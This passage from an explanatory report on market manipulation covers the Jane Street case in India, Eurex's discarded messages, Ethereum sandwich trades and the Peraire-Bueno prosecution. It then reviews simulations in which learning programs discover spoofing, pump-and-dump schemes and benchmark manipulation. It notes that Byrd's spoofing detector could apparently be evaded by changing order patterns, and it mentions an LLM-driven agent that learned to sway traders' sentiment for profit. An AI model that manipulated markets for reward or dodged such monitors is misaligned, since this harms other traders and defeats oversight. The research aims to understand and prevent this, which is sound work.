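The answer may matter less for liability than for classification. One of the Indian rules SEBI cites applies to "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading. Another covers any act "amounting to manipulation" of a price or benchmark and doesn't mention knowledge, so it could apply even if nobody at the firm had understood the effect. A later section describes a simulation in which a learning program also moved a benchmark to benefit a position tied to it.

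### The tribunal in 2026

Jane Street deposited the money, which ended the trading bar in July 2025 under the order. Deccan Chronicle reported that the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026. The firm has appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, where the argument so far has been mostly about documents.

In September 2026 Jane Street told the tribunal that earlier examinations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). The firm wants the full order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied in October that the firm was asking for an "absurd" amount of data to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). The next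 day the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had already shared beyond its legal duty, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026).

On 21 October the tribunal finished hearing this dispute and reserved its decision. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) summarizes the final arguments. Jane Street said it needed the counterparties, times, prices and quantities for its defence. SEBI said the counterparties were irrelevant because it had not accused anyone of colluding with the firm. It also said its investigation was still under way. More than a year after the order, no tribunal has ruled on whether the trades were manipulative.

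SEBI pursued the same theory again in September 2026, when it acted against two related Indian companies. It accused them of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller stocks and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### Half-sent orders on Eurex

A dispute on Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, concerned messages that never became orders. The fastest firms compete to react first to each price update. Some gained time by starting to send an order before they had read the whole update. If the rest of the update made the trade unattractive, they corrupted the end of the message so that the exchange's equipment would discard it.

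On a connection that carries ten billion bits per second, each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds, so starting four bytes early saves 3.2 nanoseconds. That can decide which of two otherwise equal firms is first in the queue.

Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained that rivals were gaining an unfair advantage this way and that Eurex had tolerated it. The practice doesn't fit the usual definition of manipulation, because a discarded message never appears in the order book and can't mislead anyone about supply or demand. The objections are that it burdens shared equipment with useless traffic and rewards firms for sending messages they may not mean. A firm could respond that it was only using the network as the exchange had built it.

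Eurex changed its rules to restrict such messages. Both sides can cite the change as support, because an exchange may add a rule either to close a gap or to spell out what it thought everyone already understood.

### Sandwich trades on public blockchains

Public blockchains give an idea of what automated traders do when few rules are enforced. On Ethereum, one of the largest, anyone can see many transactions before they take effect, and traders can pay to have their own placed before or after someone else's. In a sandwich trade, a program detects that a customer is about to buy, buys first, and sells immediately after the customer's purchase pushes the price up.

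Many of these trades take place in pools, which set prices by formula. In the simplest type, the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after each trade. Suppose there are no fees and a pool starts with 1,000 coins and $1,000,000. A customer wants to spend $100,000 and will accept any amount above 82 coins.

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Coins in the pool |
|---|---|---|
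| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Program buys 47.6 coins for $50,000 | 1,050,000 | 952.4 |
| Customer buys 82.8 coins for $100,000 | 1,150,000 | 869.6 |
| Program sells its 47.6 coins for $59,706 | 1,090,294 | 917.2 |

The program makes $9,706. Without it, the customer would have received 90.9 coins, about eight more. The program faces little risk if it can arrange for all three trades to take effect together or not at all.

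In *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, Qin, Zhou and Gervais counted 750,529 sandwich attacks on Ethereum from December 2018 to August 2021, with a total profit of about $174 million, or an average of $232 each. Such counts are based on patterns in public records, so they can include some coincidences and miss some disguised attacks.

A stockbroker who traded ahead of a customer's order like this would be breaking the law, but the operator of a sandwich program usually has no customer and owes no such duty. The figures show how quickly a profitable practice spreads when nothing stops it, but they aren't evidence that programs discover it by themselves, because people understood the trick and wrote it into the code.

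### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

The best-known American prosecution over this kind of trading accuses two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of stealing from the sandwich traders. They took about $25 million from sandwich programs in April 2023, in a trade that lasted about 12 seconds.

According to the indictment, the brothers ran several validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to Ethereum. They sent out bait transactions that looked like a customer's purchases of thinly traded coins. The sandwich programs bought the coins first, to resell them at a profit. When one of the brothers' validators was due to add the next block, it sent a false signature to the software keeping the block's contents secret, and the software released them early. The brothers then replaced their bait with sales of the same coins, which left the sandwich programs with nearly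 worthless coins.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They called the bait and the false signature deceptions. The defence said the brothers had outplayed predatory programs in a market where everyone was trying to do the same, and had never promised to follow the sandwich traders' preferred rules. The jury in New York could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

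As in Norway, the immediate target was a program that responded predictably. But Larsen and Veiby only traded at prices Timber Hill's program had offered, while the brothers allegedly also used a false signature to see and change transactions that were supposed to stay hidden. That makes the case against the brothers stronger than the Norwegian one, even if nobody had written a rule about how to treat sandwich programs.

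### Did the traders understand the rule all along?

In most of these cases, people looking for profit found a gap before anyone had said clearly whether they could use it, and the objections came later. Timber Hill's program ignored the size of trades, DRW's clearing house used prices for a different product, and Eurex's network discarded spoiled messages without penalty.

This account may be too generous to the firms. Traders with expensive lawyers can usually guess what a rule is for, and may be attracted by a gap in its wording. India's rules, for example, do not let foreign portfolio investors buy and sell the same shares within a day. Jane Street set up an Indian company, which was allowed to do so. SEBI accepted that this didn't specifically break the rule for foreign investors, but said it had let the firm get around the rule. The arrangement shows that the firm knew the rule, but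 not that it planned to manipulate the index, since an Indian subsidiary is also an ordinary way to do business in India.

Jane Street's trading after a warning is stronger evidence. On 6 February 2025, the National Stock Exchange, on SEBI's instructions, wrote to the firm about large options bets combined with trades that could move the index. The exchange called the pattern apparently manipulative and told the firm to refrain from it. On 15 May, in the last two hours of an expiry day, Jane Street bought about 74 billion rupees of futures on another index, the Nifty, and on the stocks in it, while holding options that would gain if that index rose. It made 1.7 billion rupees on the options.

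Jane Street did not buy the shares themselves that day. SEBI took this as an attempt to look compliant while moving the index through futures. The letter had mentioned futures as well as shares, so the switch wouldn't have complied with the letter. The firm may have sincerely believed that its trades were lawful arbitrage and that the exchange was wrong. But whatever produced the strategy in 2023, the firm had been told in February how the authorities read the rule, and its staff knew about the objection when they traded in May 2025.

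Understanding a rule's purpose can also help a firm's defence. A settlement price is supposed to reflect what a contract is worth, and DRW's bids moved the price closer to what DRW had good reason to think the contract was worth. A ban on every trade meant to influence a price would have left the clearing house's mistake in place.

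## Can a learning algorithm discover spoofing by itself?

Unlike Jane Street's staff, who could read the exchange's warning, a learning algorithm has only its reward to guide it. In a simulated stock market, a program rewarded only for profit apparently learned to spoof after ten simulated days. There is also a mathematical argument, using Nasdaq data, that spoofing can be the best policy for an ordinary market maker.

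Both results depend on order-book imbalance, which many trading programs use to predict prices. It is hard to tell how much the learning algorithm discovered by itself, because the researchers supplied some of what it needed.

### Byrd's simulated market

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulates a market with 1,010 traders. Five hundred "zero-intelligence" traders bid and offer at random around a private estimate of the share's value. Another 500 buy when the price is below their own estimate and sell when it is above. The last ten predict short-term price movements from the orders waiting in the book, so they are the only traders that an order that never trades can directly mislead.

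To check that spoofing could work in this market, Byrd first wrote a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, placed large bids just below the best bid, and waited for other traders to push up the price. Then it sold the shares and cancelled the bids. Once this proved profitable, Byrd replaced the hand-written spoofer with a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the standard method corrects the estimate:

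Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there. The discount δ makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. In Byrd's program, η fell from 1 to 0.1 as the program repeated an action.

Suppose placing a large bid costs $1 in fees. The price then rises, and the program estimates that selling its shares is now worth $500. If the bid's estimated value was zero, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the new estimate is 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 500), or $44.90. The bid itself earned nothing, but its estimated value rose because the program could then sell at a higher price. A program can learn to spoof this way without any representation of deception.

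Byrd described each situation to the program with yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether selling them would reach its profit target. The program could take six actions: buy immediately, place a bid slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel all open orders, replace an old bid with a new one, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

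### What did the program learn?

The table gives averages per simulated day. Byrd trained a detector to recognize the hand-written spoofer, then used it to score each program's behaviour from 0 to 1. The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten order-book traders, which Byrd reports separately.

| Program | Its profit | Spoofing score | Result for each slower order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
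| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning, without bids or cancellations | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning, with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, with detector adjusting rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learning, with detector adjusting choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The program with all six actions earned about 150 times as much as the one that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. The $61,764 is for bids of 2,500 shares, while the score of 0.755 is an average over six bid sizes. Byrd set these sizes, and the program did best with bids of 1,500 shares, earning $120,997 a day.

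Byrd concludes that the program had learned to spoof, because it had a high score, earned about as much as the known spoofers, and made its money mainly from the order-book traders. This evidence is good but indirect. The restricted program could neither place bids nor cancel them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cancelling. Also testing a program that could place bids but not cancel them would have helped.

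A still better test would be to train the program again without the ten order-book traders and see whether it stopped placing large bids. Byrd kept these traders in every experiment.

The profits are also weak evidence of what spoofing would earn in a real market. The gains and losses in Byrd's tables cancel out almost exactly if each amount is an average per trader. On that reading, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day to the rest of the market, and the learning program gained less than 1% of it. Most of the money went to the random and value traders, who only traded at the distorted prices. A real firm losing over $750,000 a day would change its program or switch it off, but Byrd's order-book traders followed the same strategy throughout.

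### Did the detector stop the spoofing?

Byrd then tried to keep the program from spoofing without taking away any of its actions, using a neural network to detect spoofing. The network was trained on about 2.6 million sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, about 3% of which came from the hand-written spoofer. It took a program's last 20 actions and returned a score, Θ, that was close to 1 if they resembled spoofing.

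One method reduced the reward from a profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

With a score of 0.755, a profit of $1,000 would count as only $245. The other method, called action reranking, left the reward alone and changed how the program chose its actions. For each possible action, the detector scored the recent history as if the program had already taken that action. The probability of choosing action a then became

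P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) × [1 − Θₐ]) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) × [1 − Θ_b])

where the sum covers every available action b. Suppose there are two actions, with estimated values of 5 and 4. Without the detector, the program would choose the more valuable one 73% of the time. If that action scores 0.9 for spoofing and the alternative scores 0.1, the figure falls to 4%. The formula has an odd side effect when an estimated value is negative, because multiplying it by a number below one brings it closer to zero and so makes a suspicious action more likely. This matters less for profitable spoofing, whose value is positive.

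Both methods cut the spoofing score by at least 90%, and the program still made about $20,000 a day or more. Byrd describes this as remaining profitable without learning to spoof. But each of the slower order-book traders still lost about $84,000 a day when trading alongside the reranked program, 47 times its loss alongside the program that couldn't place bids. The reranked program's results look somewhat like those of an unguided program with smaller bids. With bids of 750 shares, the unguided program earned $23,644 and each slower order-book trader lost $118,565.

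The detector's inputs make this more worrying. Byrd tested several combinations and chose to use only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side. These inputs were enough to identify the hand-written spoofer almost perfectly. But the detector didn't receive an order's size or price, so it couldn't distinguish a bid for one share from a bid for 2,500. A program could therefore lower its score by changing the pattern of its orders, for example by leaving some bids in place for longer or mixing in harmless orders, while still placing bids large enough to mislead other traders.

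The guided programs may instead have been placing genuine large bids, which also move the order-book traders. The share of large bids that traded would help to settle this, as it did in Coscia's case. Another test would be to have people label some of the guided program's sequences and train a new detector on them, this time including order sizes.

Until someone does this, the experiment shows only that the guided programs stopped resembling one spoofer. They may still have misled others. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognizes, and recommends that firms use several detectors. That would cover more known patterns, but training would still favour any profitable pattern they all missed.

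### When is spoofing the best policy?

Byrd's result comes from one simulated market and one learning method. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a paper from 2023, instead worked out what the best policy would be. Their conclusion applies to any algorithm that finds it. They model a market maker whose reward at each step is

reward = change in wealth − α(q′)²

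where q′ is her inventory after the step and α measures how much she dislikes holding inventory. Doubling the inventory quadruples the penalty. The algorithm maximizes the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less.

At each step the algorithm can place a small or a large limit order at the best price on either side, trade immediately with a market order, or do nothing. It withdraws any unfilled limit order before the next step. No single action is a spoof. The algorithm knows the market maker's inventory and the imbalance at the best prices:

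ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

V_b is the volume waiting at the best bid and V_a the volume at the best ask. In the model, the book is buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral otherwise. A buy-heavy book therefore has more than twice as much volume at the best bid as at the best ask.

The Nasdaq data, from April 2023, show how strongly trading depends on this balance. These are the figures for Apple shares:

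| | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market orders to buy, per second | 0.060 | 0.176 | 0.525 |
| Market orders to sell, per second | 0.606 | 0.179 | 0.058 |
| Chance that an offer to sell fills within a second | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Chance that an offer to buy fills within a second | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Suppose the book is neutral and the market maker wants to sell. A market order to buy arrives about every 5.7 seconds. If she places a large bid and the book becomes buy-heavy, one arrives about every 1.9 seconds, three times as often. But the chance that her offer fills within a second rises only from 12.9% to 19.1%, partly because the buyers' orders are smaller, averaging 62 shares instead of 111, and partly because her offer has to wait in the queue.

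The large bid takes up a second in which she could have been offering to sell. If she offers to sell for both seconds, the Nasdaq figures imply about a 25% chance of a sale. If she spends the first second on the large bid, the chance falls to 19%. So if all she wants is one sale within two seconds, spoofing is worse than honest trading.

The large bid is worthwhile in the model partly because it may itself trade, in which case she has bought at the lower price and can try to sell at the higher one. A market maker who doesn't mind holding inventory can alternate large bids and large offers, so that each order benefits from the imbalance left by the last. Ignoring the inventory penalty, the Apple figures imply that she would trade in about 20.5% of seconds this way, compared with about 18.2% if she placed only small orders, always on the side more likely to fill. An optimizer would choose the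 alternating strategy even though the advantage is small.

### The conditions and their limits

Cartea and colleagues prove that the best policy for some market makers includes spoofing if fill chances follow the pattern in the Apple table. Offers to sell must fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and offers to buy must do the opposite. Offers to sell must also fill more often than offers to buy in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one. The basic model assumes that a large order always tips the book to its own side.

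All six stocks in the study met the theorem's conditions on fill probabilities, whether the algorithm acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The theorem therefore guarantees that spoofing is optimal for some range of α, but it doesn't show that real market makers have an α in that range.

The market maker's tolerance for inventory matters because her large order might fill. If she strongly dislikes inventory, she does better to sell immediately with a market order. If she is more tolerant, the risk matters less to her and her best policy is to spoof more often.

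A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive because each limit order earns less and a market order costs less. If the spread shrinks to zero, the best policy never spoofs. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar result with simulated traders, where spoofing earned far less in markets where it was easy to trade large amounts cheaply.

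The weakest assumption is that the imbalance outlasts the order that caused it. The algorithm withdraws its large bid before the next step, but the book stays buy-heavy because other traders have added their own bids in response and take time to adjust. A delay of half a second or more is hard to believe in a market where the fastest firms compete over nanoseconds, though slower traders might react that late. The Nasdaq data also come from ordinary trading, in which most large orders are probably genuine, so they don't show how traders respond when a large order is withdrawn.

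Cartea and colleagues partly address this by allowing for cases where the large order fails to tip the balance of the order book. For most of the stocks, their conditions still held up to a failure rate of between 20% and 50%. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was between 4% and 20%.

The main follow-up is *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, the doctoral thesis of García Arenas (2025), who co-wrote the paper. It corrects a sign error in the objective and states the main theorem with stricter conditions. One condition requires sell offers in a buy-heavy book to fill about as often as buy offers in a sell-heavy one. Of the 18 combinations of stock and time step, all but Microsoft at half-second steps meet it.

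The thesis also tests versions of the model with a fixed end to trading, a trend in the share price, orders at three price levels, and large orders that can fill for two units. Manipulation is still sometimes optimal in each version. This makes the result less fragile, but the thesis uses the same data from April 2023, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Is it spoofing if the trader wants the order to fill?

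Cartea and colleagues count a sequence as spoofing if the market maker places a large limit order and then, one step later, a limit order on the other side. This definition includes cases in which she would be happy for the large order to fill. With Amazon's data and five-second steps, spoofing was optimal only in such cases. With Cisco's data, it was also optimal for some market makers who preferred the large order not to fill.

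The American test of intent to cancel hardly describes a trader who hopes her order will trade, even if her program cancels the remainder a second later. The European rule on misleading signals fits the model better. García Arenas accepts the distinction and, in the thesis, calls the whole pattern "quote-based manipulation", keeping the word "spoofing" for large orders that the market maker would prefer not to fill.

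García Arenas also argues that the American definition would not cover an order set to expire automatically, because nobody cancels it. A court might disagree, since someone who sets an order to expire after a few milliseconds has arguably decided in advance to withdraw it.

A more basic objection is that a market maker who wants both her bid and her offer to fill is simply making markets. García Arenas answers that in the model, at most one unit of a large order can trade, so a large order directly earns no more than a small one, and the only reason to use it is its effect on other traders. This answer is convincing within the model. The invented wheat firm's 40-lot orders were judged misleading by the same reasoning.

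In a real market, though, a large order can trade in full, and an honest market maker may want it to. The assumption also removes most of the risk of spoofing. Apple's average queue was about 600 shares on each side, so a trader would have to add roughly 620 shares to make a typical book buy-heavy. The new order would wait behind the existing queue and usually wouldn't trade within a second, but occasionally a large seller would fill all of it. Byrd's unguided program had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when its large bids traded by accident. The thesis allows two units to fill, which is still far fewer than several hundred shares.

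### Two market makers

Cartea and colleagues also put two market makers in the same market. In one experiment with Cisco's data and half-second steps, one started with four units too many and the other with four too few. Alone, each would have spoofed about eight to ten times in 50 steps. When their algorithms were trained separately and then put together, they spoofed about 21 and 20 times, because each could exploit the imbalance the other had created.

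Both algorithms then kept learning while they traded in the same market. One stopped spoofing entirely. The other spoofed about 14 times, and the first took advantage of the resulting imbalance. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. An investigator looking for large cancelled orders might charge only the firm running the second algorithm, though both algorithms had benefited.

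The paper also reports that two separately trained market makers spoof less than they would alone if both start with the same inventory. This finding is doubtful, because the figures for market makers trading alone appear to be in the wrong columns. In the Cisco example, the first market maker starts with four units in two of the columns and should have the same average in both, but the table gives 9.55 and 7.73. Reordering the columns to make the figures consistent eliminates the reported drop.

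### What did the designers supply?

Earlier work left the algorithm much less to discover. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader moving through a small grid towards a target level of growth. A blocked square stood for a contract that too few people wanted to trade. The trader could buy and sell normally or choose ready-made actions such as "manipulative buy", which stood for a complete spoof and could move the blockage out of the way. The algorithm could learn when spoofing was worthwhile, but the researchers had already decided what spoofing was and that it worked.

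Gu and colleagues also built the spoof into their program. Each time it entered the market, it placed a bid for 200 units just below the best bid, along with an offer to sell one unit. They used reinforcement learning only to set the price of that offer.

| Study | What the designers supplied | What was left to find |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | A complete spoof as a single action | When to use it |
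| Gu and colleagues | The misleading bid, including its size and price | The price of the offer to sell |
| Byrd | Six simpler actions and the size of the bids | Which action to take in each situation |
| Cartea and colleagues | Small and large orders that expire after one step | The sequence of orders |

By the test used for real cases, the manipulation in the first two studies is designed, because someone coded the forbidden pattern before training began. Byrd's program learned to spoof, since nobody programmed it to hold shares, display large bids and then sell. But Byrd had given it an action for replacing an old bid with a new one, which is a step in the hand-written spoofer's routine, and had checked beforehand that a successful spoofing strategy could be written using the program's six actions.

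Cartea and colleagues supply fewer of the steps but more of the market's response. Their model specifies in advance how other traders react to large orders, so the algorithm doesn't have to discover that influence by trying such orders on traders who might not react. In most of their work, they also calculate the best policy directly instead of training an algorithm through trial and error. A harder test would let a program choose the size of every order and trade against others that adapt when they lose money.

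## Which other forbidden strategies have learning algorithms found in simulation?

Spoofing depends on orders that don't trade, but in other simulations, learning algorithms have made money by moving prices with real trades or by trading less than competition would normally force them to. Some of these experiments left the algorithm to discover much of its strategy, while others built part of the strategy into the design. Some of the strategies they found may also be legal.

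### A pump-and-dump in a simulated market

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys a stock to push up its price, waits for others to join in, and sells to them before the price falls back. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether a program could find this scheme without starting from any trading strategy.

The simulated market has one stock, with a fundamental value fixed at 10,000, and 900 ordinary traders who take turns placing orders for one share. They forecast the price from its distance to the fundamental value, its recent trend and some random noise. Every ten turns, the program can buy or sell one share at the best available price, or do nothing. It makes 800 of these choices in a run.

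Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 choices, tried each list in the market, and ranked the lists by profit. The best 400 survived unchanged. The algorithm replaced about two-thirds of the others with lists spliced from two survivors, then gave each choice in every list outside the top 400 a 20% chance of being redrawn at random. It repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million market runs.

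The winning list bought heavily soon after trading began, and the price rose. By turn 3,000 the program was buying much less, but the price kept climbing because the ordinary traders were extrapolating the rise it had started. Between about turns 4,000 and 6,000, the program sold its shares for more than it had paid. Mizuta valued any shares left at the end at 10,000, so the program couldn't gain by propping up the final price and had to find buyers at the inflated price.

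This counts as learned manipulation by the test used for real cases, even though a genetic algorithm works by selection. The search assembled the scheme from individual purchases and sales rather than adjusting a rule that someone had written.

The simulated market made the scheme easy to find, though, because a pump-and-dump relies on trend followers, and most of the traders were almost pure trend followers. Each trader's weight on the recent trend was a random number up to 100, while the weights on fundamental value and noise went up to only 1.

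Every run also used the same random numbers, so the ordinary traders behaved identically except where the program's trades affected them. The winning list is a script for one day, which the search had replayed 15 million times. It doesn't react to anything, and Mizuta accepts that nobody can test it on a different day.

Mizuta ran the whole search only once, arguing that one success is enough to prove that a program can discover manipulation. That is true, but one run doesn't show how often a search would succeed, or whether a program could learn to recognize an opportunity for manipulation on a day not used in the search.

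People who run pump-and-dumps often use false publicity to raise the price. Similarly, in Byrd (2025), *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, a learning program that controlled a language model's social media posts learned to sway other traders' sentiment for profit.

### Why a backtest hides the strategy

Mizuta repeated the search in a market that ignored the program's trades, as a backtest does. This time the best list amounted to value investing. It consisted mostly of buying shares and keeping them, because the price happened to be below 10,000 and the scoring valued every share held at the end at 10,000.

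An algorithm can learn to profit by pushing up a price only if its trades move prices during training. Suppose a program buys 100 shares at an average of 10,020, which drives the price up, and sells them at 10,060 for a profit of 4,000. If the recorded price that day stayed at 10,000, a backtest of the same trades would show no profit, because the purchases could not raise the price of the later sales, so a search would not favor them.

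Mizuta concludes that accidental manipulation is not a concern as long as programs learn from backtests. But firms that want execution programs to limit their market impact have a good reason to train them in simulated markets that react to orders. In such a market, a program that learns that large orders are expensive also learns that orders move prices. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that hedge funds often train reinforcement-learning execution strategies in simulated markets before using them live.

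More advanced algorithms can make some use of this. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) put deep reinforcement-learning investors in a calibrated market with price impact. The investors behaved broadly like a rational investor who knew how the market worked, although in some settings they fell well short.

Training on backtests also doesn't keep a firm from selecting a manipulative strategy if it then tries 20 strategies in the live market and keeps the best, because the live market reacts to its trades. A strategy that happened to manipulate prices would earn more live than its backtest had predicted. The firm should be suspicious of the extra profit, though it would probably be pleased, because market impact usually makes live results worse than backtests.

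### A round trip that pays for itself

The profit in Mizuta's market came from trend followers. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, leave out the other traders and use a formula for how the price responds to each trade:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θ × sign(vₜ)|vₜ|^δ + σξₜ

price paid or received = Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ

Here vₜ is the number of units bought at step t, with sales counted as negative. The first line gives the market price after the trade, including the trade's lasting impact and random noise of size σ. The second line gives the trader's own price, which gets worse as the trade gets larger. When δ is below 1, lasting impact grows more slowly than the size of the trade. The paper uses δ = 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves the market price only 1.26 times as far.

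A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings, so the trades vₜ add up to zero. The paper treats a round trip as manipulation if its expected cash flow is positive. The trader has predicted nothing, so the profit can only come from the trades' effect on the price.

With δ below 1, a trader can do this by buying slowly in small pieces and selling quickly in large ones. Each small purchase raises the price almost as much as a large one would. If the trader buys α units per step for n steps and sells everything at a constant speed over the remaining T − n, the expected gain is

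A × α^(1+δ) − B × α²

where A = (nθ/2)[(n + 1) − (T − n − 1)(n/(T − n))^δ] and B = κ[n + n²/(T − n)]. The first term is the gain from moving the price, and the second is the cost of trading.

The paper sets T to 21, θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003. The best plan is then to buy for 18 steps and sell for three, which makes A about 0.0149 and B 0.0378.

| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18 | 3 |
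| Units per step | 0.184 | 1.101 |
| Lasting price change per step | +0.000084 | −0.000101 |
| Average price, compared with the start | +0.00077 | +0.00109 |

Each sale is six times as large as each purchase but moves the price only 1.2 times as far. The trader buys 3.3 units in total and sells them for about 0.0003 more per unit, an expected gain of about 0.001. With linear impact, where δ is 1, the same trades would lose about 0.001, and no round trip would be profitable at these values of θ and κ.

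The gain depends heavily on δ. If δ were 0.5, the best two-speed plan would make only about 0.00006. The model also assumes that impact never fades, so the price ends 0.0012 higher even though the trader has sold everything. In a real market, other traders would probably notice that nothing about the asset had changed and push the price back down.

### What did the learning program earn?

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a program over 500 episodes with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method in which one neural network chooses the size of each trade and another estimates how good that choice is. The program's only inputs were its holding, the time step and the price.

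They compared it with an optimizer that used the correct formulas but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from simulated orders, and with two strategies that used the true values. The table gives average profits over 1,000 new simulations, in units of 0.0001. An asterisk marks an average that differs from zero at the 5% significance level. The two estimated strategies have no asterisks because the paper tests them differently, over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

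| Strategy | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program, 500 episodes | 5* | 5* | 11 |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Two speeds, true values | 13* | 14 | 32 |
| Numerical optimizer, true values | 23* | 25 | 48 |

With the same amount of data, the learning program made a small profit at the two lower noise levels, while the estimated strategy lost heavily. With ten times as much data, the estimated strategy beat the learning program at the lowest noise level but only roughly broke even at the middle level, where 5% of its repetitions gave a significant result, about what chance would produce. At the highest level, no strategy made a reliable profit, including those that used the true values.

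The middle volatility level seems more realistic than the highest. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the highest level, 0.0168, from the volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018. But that figure is the volatility over a whole order lasting 0.39 of a day, and the model applies it to each of 21 steps. Scaled to a single step, it would be about 0.0037, close to the middle level. The program's success at the middle level is therefore relevant, but its average profit there was only 0.0005 per round trip, with a standard deviation 15 times as large.

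### Did the reward already say "buy"?

The program's reward at each step was

rₜ = Sₜvₜ − κvₜ²

A purchase costs money, so a reward based on cash flow would start with −Sₜvₜ. As written, the formula instead adds the market price to the program's reward for every unit it buys. A trade of Sₜ/(2κ) units maximizes the reward for a single step. This trade is always a purchase, and at any price above 0.009 it exceeds the 15 units the program was allowed to buy.

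The trained program bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one, because it had to finish with no holding. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the reward determined that it bought first. When they reversed the sign of the price term, the program sold first. In this model, selling first and buying back has the same expected gain.

A more serious problem is that the reward and the final sale together may produce most of the manipulation. A program that is rewarded for buying steadily, and then has to sell everything at once, will roughly follow the manipulative pattern without learning that its trades move the price. By the paper's formula, buying the same amount at each of 20 steps, up to about 0.137 units per step, and then selling it all in one step has a positive expected gain. The best such plan makes about 0.0005, the same as the program's average.

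The single-step incentive can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made the program buy as much as possible. Its purchases became smaller during training, and the spread of the final results suggests they were about 0.05 units per step. Perhaps the program learned to buy less because a large final sale was costly.

The version with the reversed sign is better evidence, since its total reward is closer to real profit. But each step's reward counted for 1% less than the one before, so selling early and buying back later scored well even if the price never moved. A more convincing test would reward the program for its actual final cash, and then train it again with linear impact. If it still bought for 20 steps and sold in the last, it would be following the reward and would not have discovered anything about prices.

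### Losing on trades to move a benchmark

Manipulation can also be profitable when the trades themselves lose money, if the trader owns something whose value depends on the prices of those trades. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, first studied this with a hand-written manipulator. In their simulated market, ten ordinary traders and the manipulator trade one asset, whose value fluctuates around 100,000. Each order is for one unit, and nobody can be long or short more than ten units.

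The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the session, which lasts 10,000 time steps. Shearer and colleagues chose this kind of average because earlier research had found it fairly resistant to manipulation. The manipulator's objective is

trading result + ψ × benchmark

where ψ is its holding in contracts tied to the benchmark, either 40 or −40. With 40, the manipulator gains 40 for every point that the benchmark rises.

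Suppose there are 25 trades in a session, and the manipulator overpays by 1,000 on five of them. This costs 5,000 but raises the average price by 200, which adds 8,000 to the value of a 40-unit benchmark holding, for a net gain of 3,000. With 50 trades, the average would rise by only 100, and the manipulator would lose 1,000. If overpaying doesn't affect anyone else's prices, it is profitable only when the benchmark holding is larger than the number of units traded. A thinly traded benchmark is therefore easy to exploit, even if its formula is sound.

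The hand-written manipulator started with an ordinary trader's price and shifted it up or down, depending on the sign of ψ. The shift could be 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. In every market setting tested, a shift of 2,500 was part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader could gain by being the only one to switch.

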